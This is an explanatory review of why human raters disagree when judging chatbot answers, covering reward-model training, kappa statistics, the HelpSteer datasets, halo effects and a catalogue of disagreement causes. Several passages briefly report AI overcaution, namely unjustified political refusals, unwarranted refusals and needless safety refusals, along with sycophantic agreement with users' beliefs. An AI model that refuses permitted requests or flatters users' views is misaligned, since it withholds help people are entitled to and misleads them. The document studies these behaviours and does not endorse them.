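# Style and substance in rater disagreement over chatbot responses

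## What does it mean for raters to disagree about style or about substance?

Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on many thousands of human judgments of earlier answers. Each judgment comes from a rater (a trained annotator, a crowdworker or an ordinary user) who is shown one answer or a pair of answers. Raters often disagree, for example by picking different winners from the same pair. They may differ over style, such as whether an answer should run to three paragraphs with bullet points, or over substance, such as whether it should have taken a side on abortion. The distinction matters because a developer can match each user's preferred length without much worry but may hesitate to match each user's preferred politics. Separating the two kinds of disagreement in real data requires careful definitions and some algebra.

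### How ratings train a chatbot

In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses between two responses to the same prompt, often on a scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An overall score grades a single response, say from 1 for unhelpful to 5 for excellent. A thumbs-up button is a crude version of this. An attribute rating scores one named quality, such as verbosity or correctness. Comparisons and overall scores record what a rater prefers but not why.

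Developers mostly train on comparisons. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, they use them to build a reward model: a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The usual recipe assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

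If the reward model gives two answers the same score, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 3 means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The chatbot then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced raters' judgments to a win or loss, even when raters marked how strongly they felt.

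The formula has no term for the rater. If 70 of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting difference is about 0.85, whether the other 30 misread the question, dislike bullet points or hold opposite politics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains in terms of social choice that pooling comparisons from people who differ produces a score that depends on whom the developer sampled and how the model combined their votes, not a neutral "human preference".

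### Style, substance and accuracy

Style is how a response says what it says: its length, formatting, formality, vocabulary and warmth. Substance is what the response asserts, recommends or takes a side on. Suppose a user asks whether voting should be compulsory, and one candidate response reads:

"Yes. Voting is a duty that citizens owe one another, and a small fine is a fair way to enforce it."

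A rival response that differs only in style might read: "Great question! I'd come down on the side of **yes**, and here's why. Voting is something we all owe each other as citizens, and a small fine is a perfectly fair way to make sure it happens 🙂". A rival that differs only in position might read: "No. Voting is a freedom that citizens may decline to use, and even a small fine is an unfair way to interfere with it." Two raters disagree about style if they split over the emoji, and about substance if they split over the yes or no and would do so in any wording.

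Style and substance are seldom easy to separate in real answers. Lambert describes style as intertwined with the information itself. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot that writes three detailed paragraphs defending one political position and offers only bullet points for the opposing one. Length and formatting usually count as style, but here the difference in them favours one side.

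Researchers also draw the line between style and substance in different places. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang studied Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, they counted length, headers, bold type and lists as style, and treated the rest of a chatbot's strength as substance, by which they mainly meant correctness. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and emotional tone to the style side in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Neither scheme has a separate category for moral and political content, the part of substance that matters most here.

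Factual accuracy is better treated as a third category. If the answer on compulsory voting added that Canada fines people who don't vote, a rater who liked the answer for that detail could look it up and find that it was false. Raters can't settle whether voting is a duty by looking it up. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) gives one reason such disputes persist despite the evidence: the parties disagree partly about which facts matter and how. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had one language model score each Arena response for accuracy from 0 to 10, and measured thirteen other features, such as length, tables and tone, separately.

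Hedging and refusals are hard to classify as style or substance. Hedging is wording that signals uncertainty or declines to commit, such as "it depends" or "some argue"; a refusal declines all or part of a request. "It depends", said of compulsory voting, could be a polite way of saying yes, or it could be the considered view that neither side has the better case. Fradkin and colleagues count hedging as a style feature, and Li and colleagues mention words associated with refusal as a possible one. Anthropic scores caveats and refusals separately when it assesses how a chatbot handles political questions, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists unjustified political refusals as one of five forms of bias. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters often disagree even when both responses refuse, so the way a response declines matters to them as well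 as the decision to decline. Classifying all hedges and refusals as style, or all of them as substance, would settle by definition a question that should be settled by evidence.

### Shared bias and disagreement

Li and colleagues found that length was the dominant style factor in Arena votes, with the effects of formatting well behind. It is tempting to read this as evidence that people disagree about length. It isn't. If every visitor liked longer answers to the same degree, the average effect would be large and length would cause no disagreement at all. A bias is a fact about the average rater, and disagreement is a fact about how raters vary around that average. Lambert allows for both when he writes that average users often like longer, complete answers but that this does not hold for every user. (The average effect is itself hard to interpret, as Li and colleagues acknowledge: a worked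 explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so some of the apparent liking for length may be a liking for quality.)

Raters may disagree because they perceive the responses differently. For example, one may find an answer preachy while another does not. Or they may perceive and like the same qualities but weigh them differently. If response A is more detailed and response B is clearer, by equal amounts, a rater who cares more about detail will pick A and one who cares more about clarity will pick B. A third possibility is that they want opposite things. If one wants a warmer answer and the other a cooler one, no change in warmth can please both.

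*GrowLoop* (2026) records a real case that could fit more than one of these explanations. Subway maintenance was about to make a user late for work on their third day in the job. One rater thought the user only needed to hear that the disruption was an acceptable excuse, while another praised the same response as logical and thorough. With a single verdict from each rater, we can't tell whether they weighed reassurance and advice differently or the first found advice actively unwelcome.

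In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what judges perceive in a response from how they weigh it, by asking them to judge individual attributes as well as choose an overall winner. Most of the judges were language models, but seven were people. On 21 pairs of responses, the people agreed with one another 57.6% of the time about the overall winner and 92.8% of the time about attributes. This suggests that people can perceive responses similarly and still choose different winners. The sample is tiny, though, and the pairs were chosen from those on which language models had already disagreed. Agreement also varied by attribute. When two language-model judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness in 91.5% of comparisons but on factual accuracy in only 64.2%, where chance would give about 50%.

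Some attributes leave more room for differing perceptions than others. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, arrange rating tasks on a scale from directly observable content, such as a word count, to content that people can judge only from their own beliefs, such as whether language is sexist or political. Length is at the observable end and political slant is near the other, so two raters who disagree over a slanted answer may want different politics or may disagree about whether the answer is slanted at all.

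The most careful test of whether raters weigh the same qualities differently or want opposite things comes from outside chatbot research. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ratings of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes from about 20,000 people. For faces, raters differed in how much each quality counted, but there was no statistically detectable group who wanted the reverse. For artworks, tastes ranged continuously from abstract to figurative, and the raters who preferred the opposite end from the majority were the tail of one distribution rather than a separate group. That tail nearly disappeared when 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks. None of these figures transfers to chatbots, but the last result is a warning that the size of a disagreement depends on who is rating as well as on what they rate.

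Part of any observed disagreement is also noise, because raters who are inconsistent in their own judgments will sometimes disagree with each other for no deeper reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a similar finding from four other language tasks, in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) followed raters as they read and found that they tend to skip the later part of responses.

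### How much each feature contributes

A simple model makes the question more precise. Write d_i for how strongly rater i prefers response A to response B, with negative values meaning a preference for B:

d_i = Σ_k w_ik Δx_k

Here Δx_k is the gap between the two responses on feature k (such as how much longer A is, or how much further to the left), and w_ik is rater i's taste weight, which is how far and in which direction that rater's verdict moves when the feature increases by one unit. The model treats the gaps as the same for everyone, so it omits differences of perception, as well as noise. Two raters weigh a feature differently if their taste weights have the same sign but different sizes, and they want opposite things if their weights have opposite signs. Fradkin and colleagues fit a fuller version, with random noise added, to Arena votes. They let the weights on style take either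 sign but never let the weight on accuracy fall below zero, which assumes that some people ignore errors but nobody likes them.

If the taste weights on different features are uncorrelated across raters, the spread of verdicts on a given pair is

Var(d) = Σ_k Var(w_k) × (Δx_k)²

Each feature contributes the variance of its taste weight times the square of the gap. The invented pairs below show how much the gap matters. In the first pair, A is much longer than B and leans very slightly further left. In the second, the difference in length is the same but the political difference is larger.

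| Pair | Feature | Standard deviation of taste weight | Gap | Contribution | Share of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small political gap | Length | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 86% |
| | Slant | 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 14% |
| Larger political gap | Length | 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 20% |
| | Slant | 2 | 1 | 4.00 | 80% |

The same raters judge every pair, and their tastes in political slant vary four times as much as their tastes in length. Yet style accounts for 86% of the spread on the first pair, because the responses barely differ politically. Raters can therefore disagree mostly about style in a dataset even when their tastes differ more over values, and a dataset whose responses barely differ in values cannot show how far its raters differ over them.

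Saying that tastes vary "four times as much" makes sense only if length and slant are measured in comparable units. Halving the size of the slant unit would double every gap in slant and halve every taste weight for it, but slant's contribution would stay the same. Also, if tastes are correlated, the shares no longer add up to the whole. Suppose raters who like long answers also tend to like left-leaning ones, with a correlation of 0.5. The spread on the first pair then rises from 1.16 to 1.56, and the extra 0.40 belongs to length and slant jointly.

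A wide spread need not produce opposite winners, either. Suppose that, for the first pair, the taste weights follow a bell curve and the average weight on slant is zero. If the average weight on length is 1.5, the average verdict is 3 in favour of A, and only about 3 raters in 1,000 choose B. If the average weight on length is 0.25, about 32% choose B. The spread is the same in both cases, but the number of dissenters differs because it depends on the size of the average preference relative to the spread. In Higashi's main sample of art raters, the average weight on the abstract–figurative line was only 0.62 standard deviations from zero, and 28% of raters fell on the opposite side of zero.

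### Kappa

Researchers who lack estimates of taste weights usually report how well raters agree, and raw percentages mislead because some agreement happens by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two raters each choose A half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so agreement on 70% gives a kappa of 0.4. For scores on an ordered scale, the quadratic weighted form weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Kraus and Kroll recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone judges every item, and Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, when each person judges only some of the items.

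A low kappa on an attribute may mean that raters disagree about it, or only that the responses hardly vary in it. *PairPref* (2026) reports a check in which one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance.

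## Can scores on separate attributes tell style from substance?

When raters score each quality of a response separately, the scores give some evidence of whether they disagree about style or substance, though less than they seem to. Raters do this in HelpSteer, a family of datasets published by the chip maker NVIDIA. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) wanted to stop reward models from scoring responses higher just for being longer, rather than to study disagreement, and thought that separate scores for length and helpfulness would help.

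### The five attributes

Raters gave each response a score from 0 to 4 on five attributes.

| Attribute | What raters judged | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | Misses the essence of the request | Fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Whether the facts are right and the response covers everything required | Entirely wrong, or no attempt at the task | Accurate and complete |
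| Coherence | Clarity, consistency of content and style, absence of repetition | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear and consistent |
| Complexity | Difficulty of vocabulary and sentence structure | Language a child can follow | Language of an expert |
| Verbosity | Length and detail, given what the prompt calls for | As concise as possible | Particularly long or wordy |

A high score for helpfulness, correctness or coherence is praise, but a high score for complexity or verbosity only describes the response, since a wordy answer may please one rater and annoy another. Verbosity is also more than a word count. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the five attributes and showed raters an example. The prompt asks whether a paragraph about a song contains any religious comments. The answer "No" scores 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same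 meaning scores 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness.

Complexity and verbosity clearly belong to style. Correctness is mostly about accuracy, but a response can also lose points for leaving part of the task undone. Coherence mixes style and substance, because a rater can mark a response down for contradicting itself or for changing its writing style halfway through. Warmth and formatting have no scores of their own.

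HelpSteer2 has no separate attribute for moral or political content, so raters' reactions to it end up in the other scores. A rater who opposes compulsory voting might give an answer in favour of it a low score for helpfulness, or even for correctness, and no one could tell from the scores that politics was the reason. In one example from the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a response to a request for eczema treatments calls the condition a sign that body and soul may be tainted, and recommends spiritual guidance. It scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness, and it fails a sixth, pass-or-fail check for safety. That check covers such things as hate speech, stereotyping and illegal activity, but not positions on which decent people disagree. NVIDIA couldn't have used the attribute scores to measure how far raters disagreed about moral and political content, however many raters it hired.

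### Why agreement rose

In the original HelpSteer, about 200 people in the United States scored 37,120 responses, but only one person rated each response, so agreement can't be measured. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA hired about 1,000 American raters through the data company Scale AI and had at least three of them score each response. The final dataset has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa at three stages.

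| Attribute | Initial kappa | After improvements | After final filter | Mean final score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 |

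Clearer guidelines account for part of the rise. NVIDIA and Scale AI settled edge cases, such as whether a coherence score should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. Agreement also rose because they discarded scores that disagreed. If the first three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more people scored the response, and only the three sets of scores that agreed most closely stayed in the dataset. Scale AI also removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. The published figures don't separate the effects of the clearer guidelines and these removals.

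Keeping only the raters who agree most can make even random ratings look consistent. Suppose five people choose between two options by tossing coins. At least three will always match, so if we keep three matching verdicts for each item, agreement is perfect and kappa is 1. HelpSteer2 is a much milder case, since its average of 3.41 raters per response implies that only about one response in five had two extra raters, but those were the responses that raters disagreed about most.

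The last filter removed about 10% of samples, those on which helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. It took no account of the other attributes, which probably explains why kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. By the end, NVIDIA and Scale AI had excluded roughly half of all the annotations. This may be a good way to make training data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may have reflected individual preferences rather than mistakes. For anyone studying disagreement, it removes much of the evidence. (*Diverging Preferences* returned to the individual HelpSteer2 verdicts and coded the reasons for disagreement by hand.)

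### What the kappas mean

It is tempting to conclude from the final kappas that raters agree about substance (0.793 for correctness) and disagree about style (0.548 for verbosity and 0.427 for complexity). The comparison doesn't hold up, because kappa also falls when scores hardly vary, as in the *PairPref* check. When two raters use the scale in the same way,

κ ≈ 1 − (mean squared gap between the raters) / (2 × variance of one rater's scores)

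The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so most responses got a 3 or a 4. Because the scores vary so little, even a modest gap between raters is large relative to that variation, which makes kappa low. Correctness scores had nearly twice the standard deviation, so a gap of the same size lowers kappa much less.

The formula can also be turned round to estimate the gap. The published standard deviations describe averages of about three raters, and individual scores must vary somewhat more than that. With an allowance for this, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between two raters was 0.89 points for helpfulness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.88 for coherence, 0.95 for complexity and 0.86 for verbosity. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that raters were about equally far apart on all five attributes. Nearly all of the difference in kappa comes from the spread of the scores. (Equal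 gaps don't mean equal disagreement in any deeper sense either, since nothing makes a point of verbosity the same size as a point of correctness.)

Raters who give a response different verbosity scores disagree about how wordy it is, but not necessarily about how wordy it should be. To learn what they prefer, we have to relate their verbosity scores to their overall scores.

Wang and colleagues correlated helpfulness with the other four attributes in the original HelpSteer. The correlation was 0.85 for correctness, 0.63 for coherence, 0.26 for verbosity and 0.24 for complexity, and together the four accounted for 73% of the variance in helpfulness. In HelpSteer2 the correlation for correctness rose to 0.94 and the one for verbosity fell to 0.06. Wang and colleagues take this fall to mean that verbosity influenced the raters less. That may be right, but the correlation could also be near zero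 if half the raters liked long answers and half disliked them, or if everyone preferred a medium length. Responses averaged about 500 characters in the original HelpSteer and about 1,500 in HelpSteer2, so extra length may have helped when answers were short and stopped helping once they were longer. These correlations pool all the raters, so they can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

### The raters' own reasons

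NVIDIA also had the HelpSteer2 raters compare the two responses to each prompt and explain their choice in writing. They could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid, but they couldn't declare a tie. The verdicts were scored from −3 to 3, with negative numbers favouring the first response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw verdicts. It rose to 0.843 when they kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart. In one of their examples, a pair with verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3 is dropped because the three most similar, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. Kappa reached 0.878 when they also removed the 22% of pairs whose average verdict rounded to zero.

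To find out what had influenced the raters, they took 6,618 written justifications and had a language model answer yes or no to whether each one discussed any of 24 factors. They then grouped the factors:

- 90.1% of justifications mentioned something close to the HelpSteer attributes, such as being informative or relevant.
- 5.9% mentioned a factor they called stylistic.
- 1.4% mentioned a form of sycophancy, such as agreeing with the user's beliefs.

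Style mattered more than it first appears, because "stylistic" here covers only traits such as being friendly, polite, funny or persuasive. Conciseness, which came up in 19.7% of justifications, and structure, in 13.5%, are also matters of style but are counted as close to the HelpSteer attributes. The language model found at least some discussion of verbosity or succinctness in 23.6% of justifications. Style in the broader sense therefore played a part in at least about a quarter of them, and the true share may be much higher because 38.0% praised or criticised how well a response was written.

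Wang and colleagues say the figure for stylistic factors is low because they instructed raters to focus on substance. Raters were to put instruction-following first, followed by correctness, formatting and clarity. They were to penalise unnecessary verbosity and, if two responses were otherwise equal, choose the shorter one. If a question had no definite answer, they were to prefer the response that expressed uncertainty. These rules left little room for personal taste in length or hedging. Raters had also just scored the five attributes, so it isn't surprising that they explained themselves in the same terms.

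The choice of justifications matters even more here, because the analysis used one per pair, always from a rater whose verdict matched the overall result. It therefore leaves out the dissenters' reasons, which would be the most useful for understanding why raters disagree.

### What changed in HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, programming questions to people with software engineering experience, and questions in 13 languages other than English to fluent speakers. The guidelines for rating single responses kept the five attributes but listed overall helpfulness last, whereas HelpSteer2 had listed it first. They also added a checkbox under correctness for unwarranted refusals and one under coherence for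 awkward phrasing or formatting.

Kappa for the comparisons was 0.890, but filtering had again removed disagreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three most concordant verdicts on each pair, then excluded the pair if those still differed by more than two points. They explain that such a gap suggests the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. They also filtered out prompts and responses with harmful content, bias or stereotypes, and told raters to skip requests for legal, financial or medical advice, such as what to do about feeling suicidal. As a result, many requests to which people with different values might want different answers were never rated. Ordinary political questions were not on the list of exclusions, but raters had no attribute under which to record a disagreement about them.

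HelpSteer3 also offers weak evidence that the strength of a preference depends partly on who manages the raters. Most preferences were clear on the science, programming and general questions, which Scale AI handled, but they clustered near a tie on the multilingual questions, which another company handled. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train raters to be more or less decisive, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave less difference between the responses.

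### Halo effects

Scores on separate attributes can tell style from substance only if raters can judge one attribute without being swayed by the others, and often they can't. In a halo effect, a rater's overall impression of a response influences their judgment of each attribute, so a response that seems good also seems accurate and clear.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check chatbot responses for ten kinds of error, while different crowdworkers gave the same responses overall scores. The researchers occasionally included a response that the chatbot had written for another prompt. Irrelevance doesn't make a response's facts less true, and the instructions said to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms, but raters still found more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced responses. They did not find more repetition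 or bad formatting. This suggests that the halo effect spreads mainly to qualities that take effort to check. Raters also agreed more about refusals, which are easy to spot, than about factual errors (0.94 against 0.64 on a measure related to kappa).

The published HelpSteer2 figures also hint at this. With a kappa of about 0.79, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.92. If raters' errors on helpfulness and correctness were independent, the correlation between the two averages couldn't exceed 0.92, even if the underlying qualities were identical. The actual correlation was 0.943, so raters who scored a response unusually high or low on one attribute tended to do the same on the other. A halo would produce this pattern, but so would a rater who alone noticed a factual error and reasonably lowered both scores. The correlation therefore suggests a halo but doesn't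 establish one.

There is also evidence that the halo effect is limited. The seven people in *JudgeProfile* agreed with one another far more often about attributes than about which response was better overall. If each person had judged the attributes to match their favourite response, people with different favourites would have disagreed about the attributes too.

### Confident wording and factual accuracy

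Hosking and colleagues also tested whether the halo carries over from style to substance, which is when it matters most for this question. They gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer in a cautious, uncertain way or in an authoritative, persuasive one, and collected judgments on 1,500 responses. One group of crowdworkers gave overall scores, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each response was. The three researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, as an estimate of the truth.

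Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive responses. They found more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers attributed the lower error rate to the cautious responses being shorter and so making fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall score.

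The overall scores are hard to interpret because the hidden instructions changed more than the wording. One chatbot, told to sound unsure about how to make sloe gin, said it didn't know and explained ordinary gin instead, which is a worse answer regardless of tone. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, although the main results exclude refusals. The finding on factual errors is more reliable because it compares two judgments of the same response, so any change in content affects both. Its main weakness is that the researchers' own judgments were treated as correct, even though they knew what they were testing.

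The experiment is three years old, and its chatbots, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, are long out of date, so the size of the effect may well be different for current ones. Later work gives a reason to think the problem could persist in some form. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations were, as scored by an automatic detector, and how certain the model was internally. People's ratings of assertiveness agreed fairly well with the detector's, at 0.55. A rater who trusted confident wording would therefore be relying on a cue almost unrelated to the model's certainty.

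A disagreement about tone may show up as a difference in correctness scores. If one rater finds a confident voice reassuring and another finds it suspicious, they may score the same response differently for correctness without either checking a fact.

### Statistical control for style

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring style with a program. Binghai Wang and colleagues (2025) did so in *WorldPM*, while training a reward model on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They wanted to know why the model didn't get better at predicting people's subjective choices with more training data.

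For each pair, they measured the relative difference in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. An answer of 300 words against one of 100, for instance, has a relative difference of (300 − 100) / (300 + 100) = 0.5, before rescaling. They then predicted the rater's choice from

R = αD + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄

Here D is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers, each Z is the difference in one style feature, and σ(R) is the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first answer. α and β are the weights that best fit the raters' choices. If adding the style terms improves the predictions a lot, the raters' choices depended on style in a way the reward model did not capture.

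The style terms made a substantial difference for Arena votes and GPT-4's choices, but very little for HelpSteer2. Length mattered more than formatting. Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute HelpSteer2's stability to its strict quality control. This seems likely, since its raters were told to put instruction-following and correctness ahead of formatting and to penalise padding.

The result is less informative about disagreement. Each β is a single weight for all raters, so it captures a shared bias, and opposite tastes in length would cancel out, as they would in the correlations. Many of the most disputed judgments had also been removed from HelpSteer2 before the test. The effect of the control also depends on the reward model as well as on the raters. It grew as the model became larger and was trained on more data, because the model's scores depended less on style.

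In *WorldPM*, the five attributes behave more like two scores, one for general quality and one for length. As training went on, the reward model's performance on helpfulness, correctness and coherence rose and fell together, while its performance on complexity and verbosity followed length. This might reflect a halo effect, or good answers might tend to be good in several ways at once.

### Better uses of attribute scores

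Attribute scores can show whether raters perceive a response the same way and, together with overall scores, roughly how much each quality counts on average. They can show individual tastes only if the study is designed differently from HelpSteer. A researcher would get the features of each response from a program or from other people's scores, so that one rater's halo effect couldn't bias both the feature scores and the overall verdicts. The researcher would then measure how each rater's verdicts changed with those features. This requires many verdicts from each rater, but HelpSteer2's raters judged only a few dozen pairs each on average.

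Separating style from substance in moral and political content first requires responses that take different positions and a record of those positions. PRISM, a dataset that includes conversations about values and controversial subjects, comes closer to meeting this requirement, though halo effects could also distort its attribute ratings.

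## What do raters disagree about on everyday requests?

The most direct evidence that people disagree mainly about style when they judge answers to ordinary requests comes from *Diverging Preferences*, by Michael Zhang and colleagues. They read samples of disputed pairs of responses from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to work out why raters had chosen different winners. They also restored the HelpSteer2 pairs that divided raters most, which NVIDIA had dropped. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and none of the causes they list is moral or political. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because ordinary requests give raters little to disagree about morally or politically.

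### Two sets of individual verdicts

MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four raters judged each pair, and each could declare a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models, two of the four had a graduate degree in a relevant field and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers. About a quarter of the individual verdicts were ties. Raters also compared the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but none of these measures style or political position.

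NVIDIA first published only average scores for HelpSteer2 and later released the individual raters' scores, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Zhang and colleagues used about 12,000 pairs of responses, each with three to five raters. The raters had scored each response separately for helpfulness, so the researchers inferred preferences from the scores, treating a one-point gap as a slight preference and a gap of two or more points as a significant one.

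They called a pair a diverging preference if raters chose different winners, unless every verdict was a tie or a slight preference. Suppose two raters slightly prefer A, one declares a tie and one slightly prefers B. That pair doesn't count, but it would if either of the raters who chose A had thought A was significantly better.

By this rule, raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Quadratic weighted kappa for the preferences was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, so raters agreed only a little more often than they would by chance.

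These figures don't show that MultiPref's raters had more varied tastes, because the share of diverging pairs depends on how many people judge each pair. If every rater had a 20% chance of choosing the less popular response, three raters would split on 48% of pairs and four raters on 59%. NVIDIA also gave its raters detailed rules about what to value, which would have reduced disagreement.

Many of the disagreements were also lopsided. The researchers set aside 500 pairs from MultiPref and 576 from HelpSteer2 for testing reward models. In MultiPref, 178 of these pairs diverged, but only 74 had some raters who significantly preferred A and others who significantly preferred B. In HelpSteer2, 147 diverged and 69 had strong preferences on both sides. So in more than half of the diverging pairs, at least one side had only a slight preference. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*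 showed that people often don't stand by slight preferences, so some pairs probably diverged because one rater chose almost arbitrarily.

### The ten causes

Zhang and colleagues sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten causes in four classes. The percentages are shares of diverging pairs.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself as a server and the other displays a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
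| Style | Verbosity | On whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response lists factors in 356 words and the other says in 53 that it depends on the person | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Two responses compare regional styles of hot pot, one in a numbered list of features and the other under a heading for each region | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two responses give a recipe for refried beans in the manner of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
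| Style | Complexity | One response explains Schrödinger's cat by way of the Copenhagen interpretation, and the other by way of the absurd results of applying quantum mechanics | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one response says that none is acceptable and the other offers some | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Given a garbled sum, one response says that it can't be evaluated and the other tries an interpretation | 4% | 4% |
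| Refusals | Comply vs. refuse | Asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one response declines and the other joins in | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse vs. refuse | Asked why Latinos are privileged, both responses object to the question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other errors | Asked for an efficient way to solve a problem in number theory, each response names an algorithm that does something else | 14% | 24% |

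A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so the percentages add up to 161% in the MultiPref column and 162% in the HelpSteer2 column. The refusal rows also overlap with one another, because "safety" and "capabilities" are reasons for refusing, while the other two rows describe which kinds of response the raters were comparing. The pet example is both a safety refusal and a comparison between a refusal and an answer that complies.

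The verbosity figures are evidence of disagreement, unlike the average effect of length in Arena votes. People compared the same two answers and preferred different ones, apparently because some wanted more detail, explanation or examples and others wanted less.

The errors class covers disagreements about mistakes in the responses' accuracy. A rater may miss a mistake, or two raters may notice the same one and disagree about how much it matters. The preprint's abstract calls this class "annotation errors", which suggests careless raters, but only a rater who misses a mistake has judged badly.

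### How reliable is the coding?

Zhang and colleagues developed the list by reading 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each, to see whether they would assign the same causes. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. (These kappas measure agreement between the researchers about causes. The much lower figures of 0.268 and 0.389 measure agreement between the raters about responses.)

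That is respectable for a task that allowed any combination of ten labels, because this kappa gives no credit for partial agreement. If one researcher chose "verbosity" and another chose "verbosity" and "format", that counted as full disagreement. The team also calculated a form of Krippendorff's alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping labels (one third in this example). This alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

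The samples are small, and it isn't clear which of them produced the published percentages. In a sample of 50, every percentage would be an even number. Nineteen of the twenty published figures are even, but the 5% for comply vs. refuse would be impossible in such a sample. The 95% confidence interval for verbosity in MultiPref would run from about 26% to 52% with 50 pairs, and from about 29% to 48% with 100. If the samples were that small, the differences between the datasets on format and errors could easily be chance. But the gap on safety refusals, 16% against 0%, would be unlikely to arise by chance even with 50 pairs from each dataset.

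### How much of the disagreement is about style?

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as complexity, verbosity and differing interpretations of underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than rater mistakes. In the more cautious abstract of the published version of *Diverging Preferences*, they attribute the majority to factors such as underspecification or response style. Both claims are about style and underspecified tasks combined, not style alone.

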